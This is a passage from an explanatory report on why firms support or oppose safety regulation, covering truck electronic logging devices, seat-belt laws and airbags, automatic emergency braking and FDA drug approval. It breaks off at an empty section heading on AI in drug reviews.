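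OOIDA later put the cost of installing the devices at $1.8 billion and said that small businesses had paid most of it, according to FreightWaves' *Trucking groups clash over logging driver work hours*. But the price of the device may have mattered less than the hours it recorded. With an accurate log, a driver who earned $60,000 a year by driving 12 hours a day and writing down 11 would lose a twelfth of that income, or $5,000, more than ten times the price of a $400 device. A carrier whose drivers already obeyed the limits would lose no driving time and face less competition from carriers whose drivers did not.

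Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2019) found in *Did the Electronic Logging Device Mandate Reduce Accidents?* that many large carriers had installed electronic logging devices before the mandate and seldom broke the limits on driving hours.

#### What the mandate did to safety

The US Department of Transportation had predicted that the mandate would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year. Scott, Balthrop and Miller tested this in the published version of *Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (2021). They compared small carriers, which the mandate forced to change, with eight large carriers that it hardly affected because they had installed the devices years earlier. If violations or crashes changed more among the small carriers, the mandate was a likely cause. The data covered about four million roadside inspections and all crashes in federal records from January 2017 to September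 2018.

After the mandate, carriers with a single truck had 43% fewer violations of the hours limits, according to the University of Arkansas' *New research questions benefits of federally mandated truck monitoring devices*. Their violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose by 26%. Crashes among small carriers did not fall compared with crashes among large carriers, and may have risen. Supply Chain Dive reported that the share of inspections across the industry that found an hours violation dropped from 6% before the mandate to 3.8% under light enforcement and 2.5% under strict enforcement.

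Scott and colleagues suggest that drivers who could no longer work longer hours drove faster instead. Their data cover less than nine months after the mandate began, so they cannot show whether drivers later adjusted. The comparison group is also small, at eight carriers. Still, the study gives little support to the safety argument for the mandate, and the drop in violations shows that the mandate changed how small carriers competed.

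#### Devices that falsify the logs

Makers of electronic logging devices (ELDs) certify their own products, and some sold devices that helped drivers understate their driving time. On 12 November 2026 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which enforces the ELD mandate, took 133 devices off its approved list, the most it had ever removed at once. Lockridge (2026), in *FMCSA Removes 100-plus ELDs From its Certified Device List*, reports that some providers let carriers phone a support line to erase driving time. Others produced logs that showed trucks travelling at up to 130 miles an hour, which made the driving time look shorter.

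ATA and OOIDA both supported the removals (Guthrie 2026, *ATA, OOIDA back FMCSA ELD removals*). ATA wants independent bodies to certify the devices. OOIDA had already asked for a proper certification process, even while asking the government to repeal the mandate or exempt small carriers with good safety records. A small carrier that opposed the mandate but now obeys it loses business to competitors that falsify their logs. It also risks paying for a device that the government later bans.

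### Large employers and the first workplace safety laws

The same question arises with the mine and factory safety laws that American states passed between 1869 and 1930. Large employers had reason to resist laws that reformers aimed at them. But many already ran safer workplaces than small firms, and a law that made those practices compulsory would mainly have raised their competitors' costs. Large employers also had political influence. In 1909, factories with more than 500 workers made up less than 2% of the total but employed about a quarter of manufacturing workers.

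Fishback (2006), in *The Irony of Reform*, compared states by the average size of their workplaces. If large employers had obstructed safety laws, states with larger workplaces should have passed them later, made them narrower and spent less on enforcing them. If large employers had wanted to burden competitors, the opposite should have been true.

After taking other influences into account and studying the history of particular states, Fishback concluded that large coal mine owners had obstructed reform. They limited what the laws covered, weakened enforcement and pressed for rules that inspectors enforced more against workers than against managers. States with larger mines did tend to pass laws earlier, but they also tended to have more unions and larger coal industries, and both were more closely linked to early laws than mine size was.

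In manufacturing, states with larger factories passed laws earlier. Large firms may have wanted to burden their competitors, but reformers would also have pushed hardest in those states, since they blamed mechanised workplaces for much of the danger. Fishback's comparison cannot separate these two explanations. His state histories show that manufacturers sometimes shaped the laws to their advantage and that officials often enforced them poorly.

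### Did costs fall for everyone, or did early buyers want rivals to pay?

If compliance costs fall for every firm, opposition to a rule should fade, but firms should have little reason to campaign for it. If early buyers want competitors to bear the same cost, firms that already comply should support the rule and those that do not should oppose it.

The vinyl chloride case fits the explanation that costs fell for everyone. New processes and ordinary engineering made the rule affordable, which is enough to explain why the predicted closures never happened. Licence fees gave some manufacturers another reason to like the rule, but they gained by selling technology rather than by burdening competitors.

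Lower costs explain less in the cotton dust case. They help explain how the industry adapted, but Viscusi thought the remaining cost was still very high. A firm that cared only about its own costs should have welcomed a cheaper rule, or been indifferent to one if it had already bought its machines. A vested interest in the original rule makes more sense if large firms expected it to burden other firms, but nobody has shown that they lobbied for that reason.

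The evidence from share prices is inconclusive. Feroz and colleagues describe two earlier studies. Maloney and McCormick followed 14 textile firms over twelve months around 1980, when the rule took effect, and found that their shares did better than the wider market would predict. Hughes, Magat and Ricks looked at 17 events in the rule's history and found that cotton firms lost about 23% of their value. Even a loss that large is compatible with later support, because investors were counting the cost of machines that firms had yet to buy, and a firm that had already bought them would ignore that cost when deciding whether to defend the rule.

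The best evidence that early buyers wanted rivals to pay comes from trucking. Electronic logging devices were cheap for everyone, yet small operators fought the mandate up to the Supreme Court. The Truckload Carriers Association went from opposing the mandate to supporting it as its members adopted the devices, and its chairman publicly welcomed the effect on competition. However, the carriers that already had devices were the largest, with more to lose from lawsuits and damaged reputations, which could also explain their support. A better test would compare large carriers that still used paper logs in 2010 with large carriers that had already switched.

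## Why did carmakers lobby for seat-belt laws?

In the 1960s American carmakers complained that seat belts were ugly and expensive and that drivers did not want them. The federal government later tried to make carmakers fit equipment that protects people who do not buckle up, then offered to drop the requirement if enough states passed laws making people wear seat belts. In 1984 the carmakers founded a group called Traffic Safety Now to campaign for those laws. Unlike trucking companies with electronic logs, which gained when their competitors had to buy them too, the carmakers wanted to pass a burden to their own customers.

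### The ignition interlock

Federal standards have required lap and shoulder belts in the front seats of new cars since 1968. Waters, Macnabb and Brown (1998), in *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*, partly blame carmakers for the public's dislike of these belts. European cars already had a single belt that adjusted itself, but American companies fitted separate lap and shoulder belts with two buckles. The companies also put the cost at $23 to $34, while two senators who investigated estimated about $3. In 1982 only 11% of drivers wore a belt.

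The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal car safety standards, therefore began looking for protection that needs no action from the driver, known as a passive or automatic restraint. It favoured the airbag, a cushion that inflates in a frontal crash. Carmakers had helped develop airbags and reacted well to the agency's first proposal in 1969. By 1973 they opposed it because they worried about cost, Japanese competition, lawsuits and the danger to children standing in front of the bag.

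Ford suggested a cheaper device, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. *The U.S. Air Bag Regulations* (Nishida, 1996) cites a congressman's account that the White House made NHTSA accept the interlock after the presidents of two large carmakers had visited President Nixon. The interlock appeared in new cars in the autumn of 1973.

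An interlock needed only some wiring and simple sensors under the seats, so it cost the carmaker little, but it interfered with every trip. More than 98% of the people who wrote to NHTSA about it opposed it. *When New Seat Belt Laws Drew Fire* (Roos, 2020) quotes the law professor Jerry Mashaw as saying that Congress received more letters about the interlock than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", when Nixon had the Watergate special prosecutor dismissed. In October 1974 Congress ended the requirement and limited the warning buzzer to eight seconds. It also gave itself 60 days to veto any later rule on restraints.

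Drivers complained about the interlock because it annoyed them several times a day and a complaint cost only a stamp, even though Olson's theory of groups would lead us to expect silence from millions of people with a small stake each. Nobody with much money at stake wanted to defend the device, since Ford had proposed it as a way to avoid installing airbags.

### The passive-restraint rule and the State Farm case

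General Motors offered airbags as an option on some large cars from 1974 to 1976. It had tooled up for 100,000 cars and sold about 10,000. In 1977 Transportation Secretary Brock Adams ordered passive restraints in all new cars, starting with large ones in September 1981 and ending with the smallest two years later.

Carmakers could meet the rule with either airbags or automatic belts, which move into place when the door closes or the engine starts. By the late 1970s nearly all of them planned to use the belts. Two of the main airbag suppliers, Eaton and Allied Chemical, left the business in 1978.

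President Reagan took office in 1981 promising to ease regulation of industry, and later that year NHTSA withdrew the rule. The agency's administrator, Raymond Peck, argued that carmakers would put detachable automatic belts in almost every car, so the public would pay for equipment that many people would disconnect.

State Farm, a large car insurer, sued NHTSA over the withdrawal. The United Auto Workers, the main union in the car factories, filed a brief on the insurer's side, as did public health groups, according to the D.C. Circuit's *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co* (1982), the appeals ruling against NHTSA. The carmakers' workers therefore did not share their employers' position. In June 1983 the Supreme Court agreed that the withdrawal was "arbitrary and capricious". It reasoned that if people would disconnect automatic belts, the agency should have considered requiring airbags.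 The court also wrote that the industry had "waged the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag and lost".

### The 1984 rule and its escape clause

The ruling left Elizabeth Dole, who had become Transportation Secretary in 1983, with little chance of dropping the rule again. Her advisers looked for a way to get more people wearing belts quickly, since passive restraints would take years to spread through the cars on the road. On 11 July 1984 she ordered passive restraints in 10% of each company's cars from September 1986, 25% from September 1987, 40% from September 1988 and all from September 1989. The requirement would lapse if, by 1 April 1989, states with two-thirds of the US population had passed laws making people wear belts.

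NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1984) estimated what each measure would cost and how many deaths it would prevent each year, compared with the 12.5% belt use at the time.

| Measure | Added price of a car | What people in the car must do | Deaths prevented a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belt-use laws in every state | None | Buckle up on every trip | 2,830–7,510 |
| Automatic belts | $40 | Leave the belt connected | 520–7,510 |
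| Airbags for the whole front seat | $320 | Nothing | 4,410–8,960 |

The ranges for belts are wide because nobody knew how many people would use them. The figures are based on the assumption that 40% to 70% of people would obey a belt law and 20% to 70% would leave automatic belts connected.

A belt law could therefore save about as many lives as airbags if most people obeyed it, without adding to the price of a car. Instead, drivers and passengers had to buckle up, and could be fined if they didn't. Nishida cites a calculation that fastening belts takes $6,442 worth of a driver's time over the years of owning a car, while the reduction in risk is worth $5,249. The figure for time looks much too high. Someone who takes five seconds to buckle up, four times a day for ten years, spends about 20 hours on it, so the estimate would value an hour at more than $300. But people who disliked belts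 still felt the burden of wearing them, and that burden did not appear in any carmaker's accounts.

### What the campaign cost the carmakers

Nishida says carmakers spent $15 million on the belt-law campaign, while the National Motorists Association, a drivers' group that opposes belt laws, says they spent $100 million. Nishida's figure is safer to use because the association had an interest in making it look as if the industry had bought the laws.

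Either sum was small next to the cost of the rule. Americans bought roughly 10 million new cars a year in the late 1980s, so even automatic belts at $40 a car would have cost $400 million a year. If carmakers had passed on 90% of that to buyers, they would still have lost $40 million a year. Full airbags at $320 a car would have cost $3.2 billion a year. A carmaker could therefore find the campaign worthwhile even if it expected to bear only a small share of the cost.

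Executives from GM and Chrysler lobbied state legislators in person. One Illinois lawmaker, whom Roos quotes, said he hadn't seen a bill "this heavily lobbied in a long time". Some people accused GM of hinting that states without a belt law would lose the chance to host its planned Saturn factory. GM called the accusation "absolutely ridiculous". The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) found that by 1985 legislators had introduced belt bills in nearly every state without a belt law. Dole had announced a $40 million programme to promote belts, half of it from private sources, but Congress authorised only about $7.5 million.

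Ralph Nader, the best-known campaigner for car safety, attacked the carmakers' motives in a newspaper column of the time, *GM Seat Belt Drive Merely a Smoke Screen to Kill Air Bags*. But the carmakers had a good argument for belt laws, since NHTSA estimated that a lap and shoulder belt cuts the wearer's risk of dying in a crash by 40% to 50%, and an airbag alone by 20% to 40%. They had also favoured belt laws before Dole's rule, and had objected when her department first suggested linking the laws to passive restraints. The clause explains the timing and scale of their campaign better than it explains why they supported belt laws.

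### Why the clause never took effect

*Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005) is the fullest account of what happened next. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body that campaigned for airbags, published the book. Albaum had been an insurance executive and a member of the IIHS board. He sets out the arguments on both sides but tells the story partly as a participant.

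Carmakers needed qualifying laws in states with two-thirds of the population, and a law qualified only if it met seven conditions. Among other things, it had to set a fine of at least $25, allow only medical exemptions, and let courts reduce the damages of crash victims who had not worn a belt. Opponents could disqualify a state by changing one line of its bill.

Insurers and safety groups agreed that belt laws could save lives, but they objected to treating the laws as a substitute for passive restraints. They therefore lobbied for belt laws that would not count toward ending the federal passive-restraint rule. The National Safety Council's Washington representative announced the strategy in October 1984. New Jersey set a maximum fine of $20. Illinois barred courts from reducing damages for unbelted crash victims. Massachusetts provided that, if the federal rule lapsed, every car sold in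 the state would still need automatic protection. California did the same and added a "poison pill", which would cancel its belt law as soon as the federal government counted it. The Los Angeles Times' *$36 Million Buys Clout in the Capitol* reported in 1985 that California's insurers spent more than $280,000 to get that law passed.

Insurers also challenged the clause in court. In 1986 the judges in *State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co. v. Dole* declined to rule on it because Dole had not yet used it, but they noted that the laws passed so far, in states with half the population, apparently did not meet its conditions. Dole's department had refused to say in advance which laws would count, so that states would keep passing them. The number of states with belt laws peaked at 27, then fell when Nebraska and Massachusetts repealed theirs at the end of 1986. The clause expired on 1 April 1989, and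 the rule stayed in force.

This strategy weakened enforcement. Many of the compromise laws allowed the police to fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, and by the end of 1986 only 8 of the 25 states with belt laws had given the police full power to enforce them. IIHS surveys found that people used belts more where the police had that power. Even so, the laws raised belt use somewhat. In the first half of 1986, 46% of drivers wore belts in surveyed cities whose states had laws, compared with 39% across all the cities surveyed.

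Carmakers also had to fit passive restraints to 10% of their cars from September 1986, two and a half years before they would know whether the rule would survive. They couldn't count on its repeal, so they designed equipment to meet it while they lobbied against it. Each year of the phase-in reduced what repeal would save them, just as repeal would have saved little for textile mills that had already bought new machines.

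### Why the number of cars decided the cost

Carmakers had long said that airbags cost too much. *The Ability of Automakers to Introduce a Costly, Regulated New Technology* (Abeles, 2004) collected estimates made between 1976 and 1982 of how much an airbag system would add to the price of a car. Industry estimates averaged $579, while those from government, insurers and similar sources averaged $266, both in 1982 dollars.

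Much of the gap came from assumptions about volume. GM expected airbags to add $581 to the price of a car if it made 400,000 cars with them, but $193 if it fitted them to nearly all its cars. Ford's estimates fell from $828 at 200,000 cars to $235 at higher volumes. Mark-up explained some of the rest. According to a 1979 government memo with the subject line "Outrageous Air Bag Costs", Ford expected to spend about $300 on each system and charge $825.

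Engineers who took apart a Ford Tempo's driver airbag for NHTSA in 1988 found the same pattern. They estimated its price at $815 if Ford made 25,000 and $258 if it made 350,000, in dollars of the time. The formula from the start of this report, *F*/*q* + *v*, shows what those two prices imply:

*F*/25,000 + *v* = 815

*F*/350,000 + *v* = 258

These figures imply a fixed cost of about $15 million and a per-unit cost of about $215. The fixed cost adds $600 to each car in the small run and $43 in the large one. This estimate rests on only two data points, and it ignores the fall in per-unit costs as suppliers learn. But it helps explain why Ford reportedly lost money on airbags, which it sold as an $815 option. Ford sold only about 13,500 cars with airbags for the 1988 model year, and at that volume the formula gives a cost of more than $1,300 per car.

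Carmakers could meet the rule with automatic belts, so high-volume airbag production depended on what the rule required. A carmaker that expected to use belts would make few airbags, so each one would be expensive, and that expense would justify choosing belts. Abeles argues that a rule requiring airbags from the start would have broken this circle and made airbags cheaper sooner.

That may be true of the cost, but the airbags of the time also had a dangerous flaw. In the 1990s airbags killed some children and small adults in low-speed crashes, as carmakers had warned they might. Waters and colleagues think few people had listened because the companies had already "cried wolf" over seat belts. An early mandate would probably have put the same hazard into millions of cars sooner.

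Once volume rose, costs dropped quickly. A supplier told Abeles that the cost of the main airbag unit (the bag, inflator and cover) fell from more than $200 to less than $50 over about fifteen years. Costs also fell because one electronic sensor replaced the three or four mechanical ones in early systems.

### How airbags became a selling point

Mercedes-Benz began selling driver airbags in the United States as an option on some 1984 models, for $800 to $900, and soon made them standard. Its customers could afford them. Ford offered the same option on the Tempo and the Mercury Topaz, two of its cheapest models, and by May 1987 had sold fewer than 1,500 cars with it. Dealers disliked cars they had to order specially. That month Ford temporarily cut the option's price from $815 to $295.

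Ford also needed the government to give it more time. The rule as it stood would require automatic protection on both sides of every car from September 1989, and Ford could not yet make a safe airbag for the front passenger. It asked NHTSA to let a driver's airbag with an ordinary passenger belt satisfy the rule for longer. Otherwise, it argued, carmakers would put automatic belts in both seats and drop airbags.

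Before petitioning for the extension, Ford took the idea to IIHS, whose board agreed to support it. Joan Claybrook, a former head of NHTSA who had worked with Nader, thought Ford was exaggerating the problem to save money. NHTSA nevertheless granted the extension, to September 1993, in March 1987. Every carmaker backed it, including those that had fought the rule in court and now wanted to keep it in a form that suited their plans.

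In May 1988 Chrysler became the first of the large American carmakers to announce that airbags would be standard equipment. Its chief executive, Lee Iacocca, had bitterly opposed airbags when he was president of Ford. Chrysler ran full-page advertisements with the headline "Who says you can't teach an old dog new tricks?" A month later Ford made airbags standard for both front seats of the 1989 Lincoln Continental. A Chrysler official explained that selling airbags as an option made little sense when every car needed some passive restraint anyway. Making them standard also guaranteed the volume that made them cheap.

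The three big American companies went from a little over 400,000 cars with airbags in 1989 to nearly two million in 1990. One explanation is that they wanted to stand out from their Japanese competitors, most of whom had chosen automatic belts. In the 1990 model year, a third of domestic cars had airbags, compared with 6% of Japanese ones. Two years later the Japanese companies had overtaken them, with airbags in 54% of their cars against 49.5% of domestic ones.

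The share of buyers who named safety as the quality they valued most in a car also rose, from less than a tenth in the 1980s to about a third by the late 1990s. Many buyers hated automatic belts, so an airbag was partly a way to avoid one. Abeles found that carmakers passed most of the cost of airbags on to customers without any clear effect on sales.

In December 1991 Congress required airbags for both front seats in all new cars from the 1998 model year and in light trucks from the 1999 model year. A handful of senators pushed for the requirement, backed by consumer groups and insurers. By then competition was already making carmakers do most of what the law required. They had stopped fighting the airbag because customers would pay for it. Nothing in the record suggests they hoped the mandate would burden their rivals.

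### Why insurers supported every version of the rule

Car insurers backed passive restraints from the beginning, sued when the government withdrew the rule in 1981, and helped get the airbag mandate through Congress a decade later. Insurers pay for the injuries that airbags prevent, while carmakers and car buyers pay for the airbags.

NHTSA estimated in 1984 that airbags for the whole front seat would cost a buyer $364 over the life of the car, including extra fuel. They would cut insurance premiums by $76 to $158, or 21% to 43% of that cost, so buyers would lose money overall, while insurers would not. NHTSA did not count lost earnings or suffering, which are the larger part of the case for airbags.

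Premiums are also slow to follow claims. If an insurer collects $100 a year per car for injury cover and its claims fall by $10, it keeps the $10 until competitors or regulators force its prices down. Nishida adds that airbags turn some injury claims into claims for damaged cars, which are easier to predict because they seldom go to a jury.

In 1983 State Farm was urging the government to require passive restraints but refused to give its own customers a discount for having them, because it based discounts on claims and had too few to judge by. A Transportation Department official asked why NHTSA should base a national rule on the same limited data. State Farm replied that other insurers were giving discounts. It first offered its own in 1988, taking 20% off for a driver's airbag, while USAA, another insurer, offered 60% off injury cover and a $300 bonus. That autumn both NHTSA and an affiliate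 of IIHS reported that they had found no real effect of airbags on injury costs in insurance data, though few cars had airbags yet.

Some insurers did spend money directly on airbags. Travelers ordered 600 Ford Tempos with airbags for its own staff, and USAA, State Farm and Allstate bought similar cars. These orders gave Ford some of the volume it needed when dealers would not provide it.

### Automatic emergency braking

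The same companies are now contesting a rule on automatic emergency braking, a technology they developed themselves. It warns a driver of a likely collision and brakes if the driver does not react. In announcing its lawsuit, the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, calls the technology "game-changing" and points to the industry's voluntary commitment on it (*Automakers Seek Repeal of Biden Department of Transportation's Flawed Automatic Emergency Braking Rule*, 2025).

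In 2024 NHTSA made automatic emergency braking compulsory on new cars and light trucks from September 2029. A vehicle must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour, detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness, and brake for an imminent collision with another vehicle at up to 90 miles an hour (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA expects the rule to save at least 360 lives and prevent more than 24,000 injuries a year.

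Toyota, Volkswagen and the alliance were among those that asked NHTSA to reconsider its automatic emergency braking rule, according to the agency's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). NHTSA changed little. In January 2025 the alliance sued, calling the rule "practically impossible with available technology", Insurance Journal reported in *Trump Administration Reviewing US Automatic Emergency Braking Rule* (2025). Consumer Reports, which tests products and campaigns for buyers, supports the rule and called the lawsuit disappointing.

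The truck fleets welcomed a mandate that their devices already met. Carmakers also sell the feature that the rule would require, but the alliance complains that the systems in today's cars would not meet the standard. Every company would have to improve every car, so none could count on its earlier spending as an advantage. A voluntary commitment costs less because the industry can set it at a level its equipment already reaches.

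The court put the case on hold in February 2025 while the new administration reviewed the rule. In March 2026 the Transportation Department told the court that it was preparing a proposal to give carmakers two more years. The law firm Sidley reports that the 2026 federal agenda also includes changes to the tests. In April 2026 the 2029 deadline still stood, so carmakers, as in 1986, were designing cars for a requirement that the government might change.

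### Cars without drivers

Belt laws made drivers responsible for a protection that carmakers might otherwise have had to provide. Driverless cars could shift many more duties from drivers to companies. A driverless car has nobody at the wheel to fine for speeding or running a red light, so a state that wants to enforce its traffic laws has to hold the company that built or operates the car responsible.

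A company in that position could write the speed limit into its software once, at little cost per car, but its cars would be slower than human drivers who speed. On a 30-mile trip with a 60 mph limit, its car would take 30 minutes, while a human taxi driver doing 75 would take 24. The company would then have the same reason as the truck fleets with accurate logs to want stricter enforcement against everyone else. Human drivers would have reason to resist it, and the interlock showed that they can resist effectively when a rule irritates them on every trip.

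The pressing federal question for these companies is which vehicle standards apply to them. Sidley reports that NHTSA is proposing to extend certain exemptions to American manufacturers. The exemptions allow uses such as racing and display, but not sale or lease. NHTSA has already begun granting them to American driverless-car companies.

Insurers' interests could change too. They supported airbags because they paid for injuries in millions of separately insured cars. If a few large companies become liable for most crashes, those companies may cover the losses themselves. They would then save money directly whenever they prevent an injury, and insurers would have less at stake in the rules.

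## Who came to defend costly drug approval?

American carmakers certify their own cars and can start selling them at once. Drug makers must spend years testing each new drug, and they lose sales because they can't sell it until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it. Congress built this system in stages after drugs had harmed people, not at the industry's request, and several groups later found reasons to defend parts of it. Some officials see it as a model for other technologies. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett has suggested evaluating AI systems before release "like an FDA drug".

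### From honest labels to proof that a drug works

The first national drug law, passed in 1906, banned adulterated drugs and false labels but let firms sell new drugs without prior approval. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans. A 1938 law required firms to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. If the FDA did not object within 60 days, the firm could sell the drug.

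The next disaster was thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects when pregnant women took it. Almost all the victims were European, partly because the FDA had not approved the drug. Congress responded by unanimously passing the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had already attacked the industry's prices and advertising in hearings, but the law would probably have failed without thalidomide.

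Before 1962, the FDA could already reject an unsafe drug. The 1962 amendments mainly added a requirement that firms supply scientific evidence that a new drug works, as Grabowski explains in *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976). Before testing a drug on people, firms also had to submit animal test results and a plan for the human trials, which the FDA could stop. The amendments effectively ended automatic approval after 60 days, so a firm that heard nothing from the FDA had to keep waiting.

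Approval took about seven months on average in 1962 and 27 months after 1967, according to rough figures in Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas's *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978). They also quote an estimate that the cost of developing one new drug rose from $1.2 million to $11.5 million between 1962 and 1972. Meanwhile, far fewer new drugs reached the market:

| Period | New drugs introduced | Their share of prescription drug sales |
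|---|---|---|
| 1957–1961 | 233 | 20.0% |
| 1962–1966 | 93 | 8.6% |
| 1967–1971 | 76 | 5.5% |

### How much of the decline did the law cause?

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman blamed the 1962 law for the whole decline. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he estimated how the number of new drugs varied with demand, measured by prescriptions and spending on doctors, among other things. He then forecast how many new drugs firms would have introduced after 1962 if only demand had changed. They introduced about half as many, and he attributed the difference to the law.

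The law could still have been worthwhile if the missing drugs were useless. Peltzman reasoned that doctors stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so he checked whether new drugs lost sales over time, and he also looked at ratings by medical experts. He concluded that at most about 10% of new drugs were ineffective before 1962, and about the same share afterwards. *Spotlight* (1976), an admiring profile in *Reason* magazine, reports his estimate that the law had a net cost of $300–400 million a year in sickness and death that the missing drugs could have prevented.

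Peltzman's method counts anything else that changed after 1962 as an effect of the law. Thalidomide had frightened doctors and drug firms, and the economist Stanley Lebergott told a Senate committee that firms would have tested fewer risky drugs even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing". Better safety tests had also become available, and firms might have used them without the law to avoid lawsuits. Alexander Schmidt, who then ran the FDA, argued that scientists had temporarily run out of ideas. He noted that Britain, France and West Germany were also getting fewer new drugs.

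The FDA also argued that the decline was mostly in unimportant drugs. But its assessments disagreed about which drugs were important. A 1971 assessment counted 21 among those introduced in 1959, and one in 1974 counted four. New drugs' share of sales also fell about as fast as their number, which would be surprising if only the minor ones had disappeared.

Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the American law's effect from worldwide causes. Britain began to review safety before sale in 1963 but did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If American research would otherwise have followed the British trend, the law roughly doubled the cost of a new drug. Using statistical models, they estimated that the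 law multiplied the cost by 1.8 to 2.3, which accounted for more than a third of the total rise.

They chose their assumptions to avoid exaggerating the effect. British rules were tightening too, and British firms had to meet American rules to sell in the United States, so some of the British decline came from regulation. But their British figures begin in 1960, so they cover only two years before the law.

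The pharmacologist William Wardell compared the medicines available in Britain and the United States and concluded that Americans had lost more than they gained from the FDA's caution. Britain got effective drugs sooner and suffered little extra harm from side effects, Grabowski reports. But a comparison over a decade or so is weak evidence about the chance of another thalidomide, because such disasters are rare.

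### Small firms lost and large firms gained

The law raised costs more for small firms than for large ones. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, measured the size of American drug firms by their research spending and again used Britain as the comparison. Small firms suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest firms' productivity fell only moderately, and they apparently gained overall because weaker competition increased their sales by more than enough to offset the loss. According to Thomas, most of the decline in new drugs was in close substitutes for existing ones, which would have taken sales from established products.

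Suppose a large firm makes $100 million a year in profit from its existing drugs and $20 million from new ones. A rule cuts its profit from new drugs by a quarter, or $5 million. But the rule also delays competitors' drugs, which raises the firm's profit from its existing drugs by 10%, or $10 million. Overall, the firm gains $5 million a year. A small firm with no existing drugs would lose profit on its new drugs without this offsetting gain.

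That is how a firm can gain by raising its rivals' costs, but nothing suggests that large drug makers sought the 1962 law to do this. The law came from a scandal and a hostile senator. The companies had more reason to defend it afterwards. Like the textile mills that had bought new machines, they had paid for research departments that could meet the rules. Approval also helped sell their products, since doctors can't test a drug themselves and are more likely to prescribe a new one if a strict regulator has checked it. This gave large firms a motive to support the law, but it doesn't show that they acted on it.

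### Why the FDA approved large firms' drugs faster

Large firms also got their drugs approved more quickly, which looks like political influence. Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues (2004), in *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?*, tested that explanation on 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Most earlier studies had left out drugs the FDA did not approve, and including them made the large firms' advantage bigger.

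The researchers found no consistent sign that firms with larger lobbying budgets got faster approvals, as they should have if influence explained the advantage. Between 30% and 55% of the advantage came from the FDA's familiarity with firms that had applied often. That familiarity and the head start that the FDA gave to the first drugs for a disease together explained up to 70%.

One explanation for large firms' advantage in drug approval is the FDA's concern for its reputation. If the agency approves a dangerous drug, a recall will not repair the damage to its reputation and may make it worse by admitting the mistake. Officials therefore gain by waiting for more information, especially about a firm they don't know. They have less to learn about a firm that has submitted many drugs, so it can get quicker approvals even if its safety record is slightly below average. Large firms can therefore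 have an advantage without lobbying.

The study weakens the theory that firms buy favourable treatment. But lobbying budgets are a rough measure of influence, and review times don't show who wanted the law. Carpenter and colleagues also cite the economist Mary Olson, who found that the large firms' advantage had disappeared in more recent years.

### Generic makers and the 1984 law

The rules also protected brand-name drugs from copies. Before 1984, a firm that wanted to sell a copy of a newer drug often had to repeat the original maker's trials, even after the patent had expired. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let such firms rely on the original trials if they showed that their copies delivered the same amount of the active ingredient into the blood at the same rate. In return, brand-name firms got back part of the patent time they had lost to testing and review.

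The 1984 Hatch-Waxman Act gave generic drug makers a reason to support strict approval. The original maker pays for the trials, and the FDA's approval assures pharmacists that the cheaper copy is equivalent. The first generic maker to challenge a patent can also win 180 days without competition from other generics, so it has reason to defend that exclusivity rule even against other generic makers.

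### AIDS patients against delay

The FDA's caution also harms people, but Grabowski pointed out that this harm is less visible and falls on different people. Patients who die waiting for a drug usually don't know it exists.

AIDS patients knew that slow drug approval could harm them. In October 1988, protesters from the group ACT UP surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to drugs. The agency had approved AZT, the first AIDS drug, the year before, and it gave AIDS drugs a special category. In 1992 it adopted a faster route for serious diseases, called accelerated approval. Firms could win approval with early evidence, such as a rise in immune cell counts, if they ran further trials to confirm that patients benefited.

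These patients campaigned against delay, but many still wanted trials because they needed to know which drugs worked. Their pressure also helped some firms more than others. Carpenter and colleagues found that, at least until 1992, later AIDS drugs took longer to win approval than AZT, even though some were arguably better. Once one treatment was available, patients pressed less urgently for the next. Large firms may benefit most from this pattern if they are better at choosing diseases whose patients are well organised.

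### Why drug makers agreed to pay the FDA

By law the FDA had 180 days to review an application, not counting extensions, but the 23 drugs with new active ingredients that it approved in 1990 took 30 months on average. The figure comes from *Pharmaceutical R&D*, a 1993 report by OTA, the congressional office that later reviewed the cotton dust rule.

In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act. Drug makers agreed to pay fees for each application, the FDA used the money to hire reviewers, and the agency committed itself to deadlines. The industry had long resisted fees, but it accepted these because they bought time. If a drug would earn a profit of *π* a month, a faster review saves *m* months and the fee is *f*, the firm gains if

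*m* × *π* > *f*

Suppose a drug would earn $5 million a month and the fee is $1 million. Ending the review six days sooner covers the fee, and ending it a year sooner is worth $60 million. Delay is more expensive when a drug is patented, because the patent keeps running while the firm waits, although the 1984 law restores some of that time.

A drug that would earn $50,000 a month gains only $600,000 if its review is a year shorter, so the same fee would not be worth paying. Congress later let small firms get the fee waived for their first application, which removed much of their reason to object.

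User fees also made the FDA rely on the firms it regulated for part of its budget. Congress must renew the fees every five years, so drug makers regularly get a chance to negotiate over the deadlines.

### What AI has done for drug reviews

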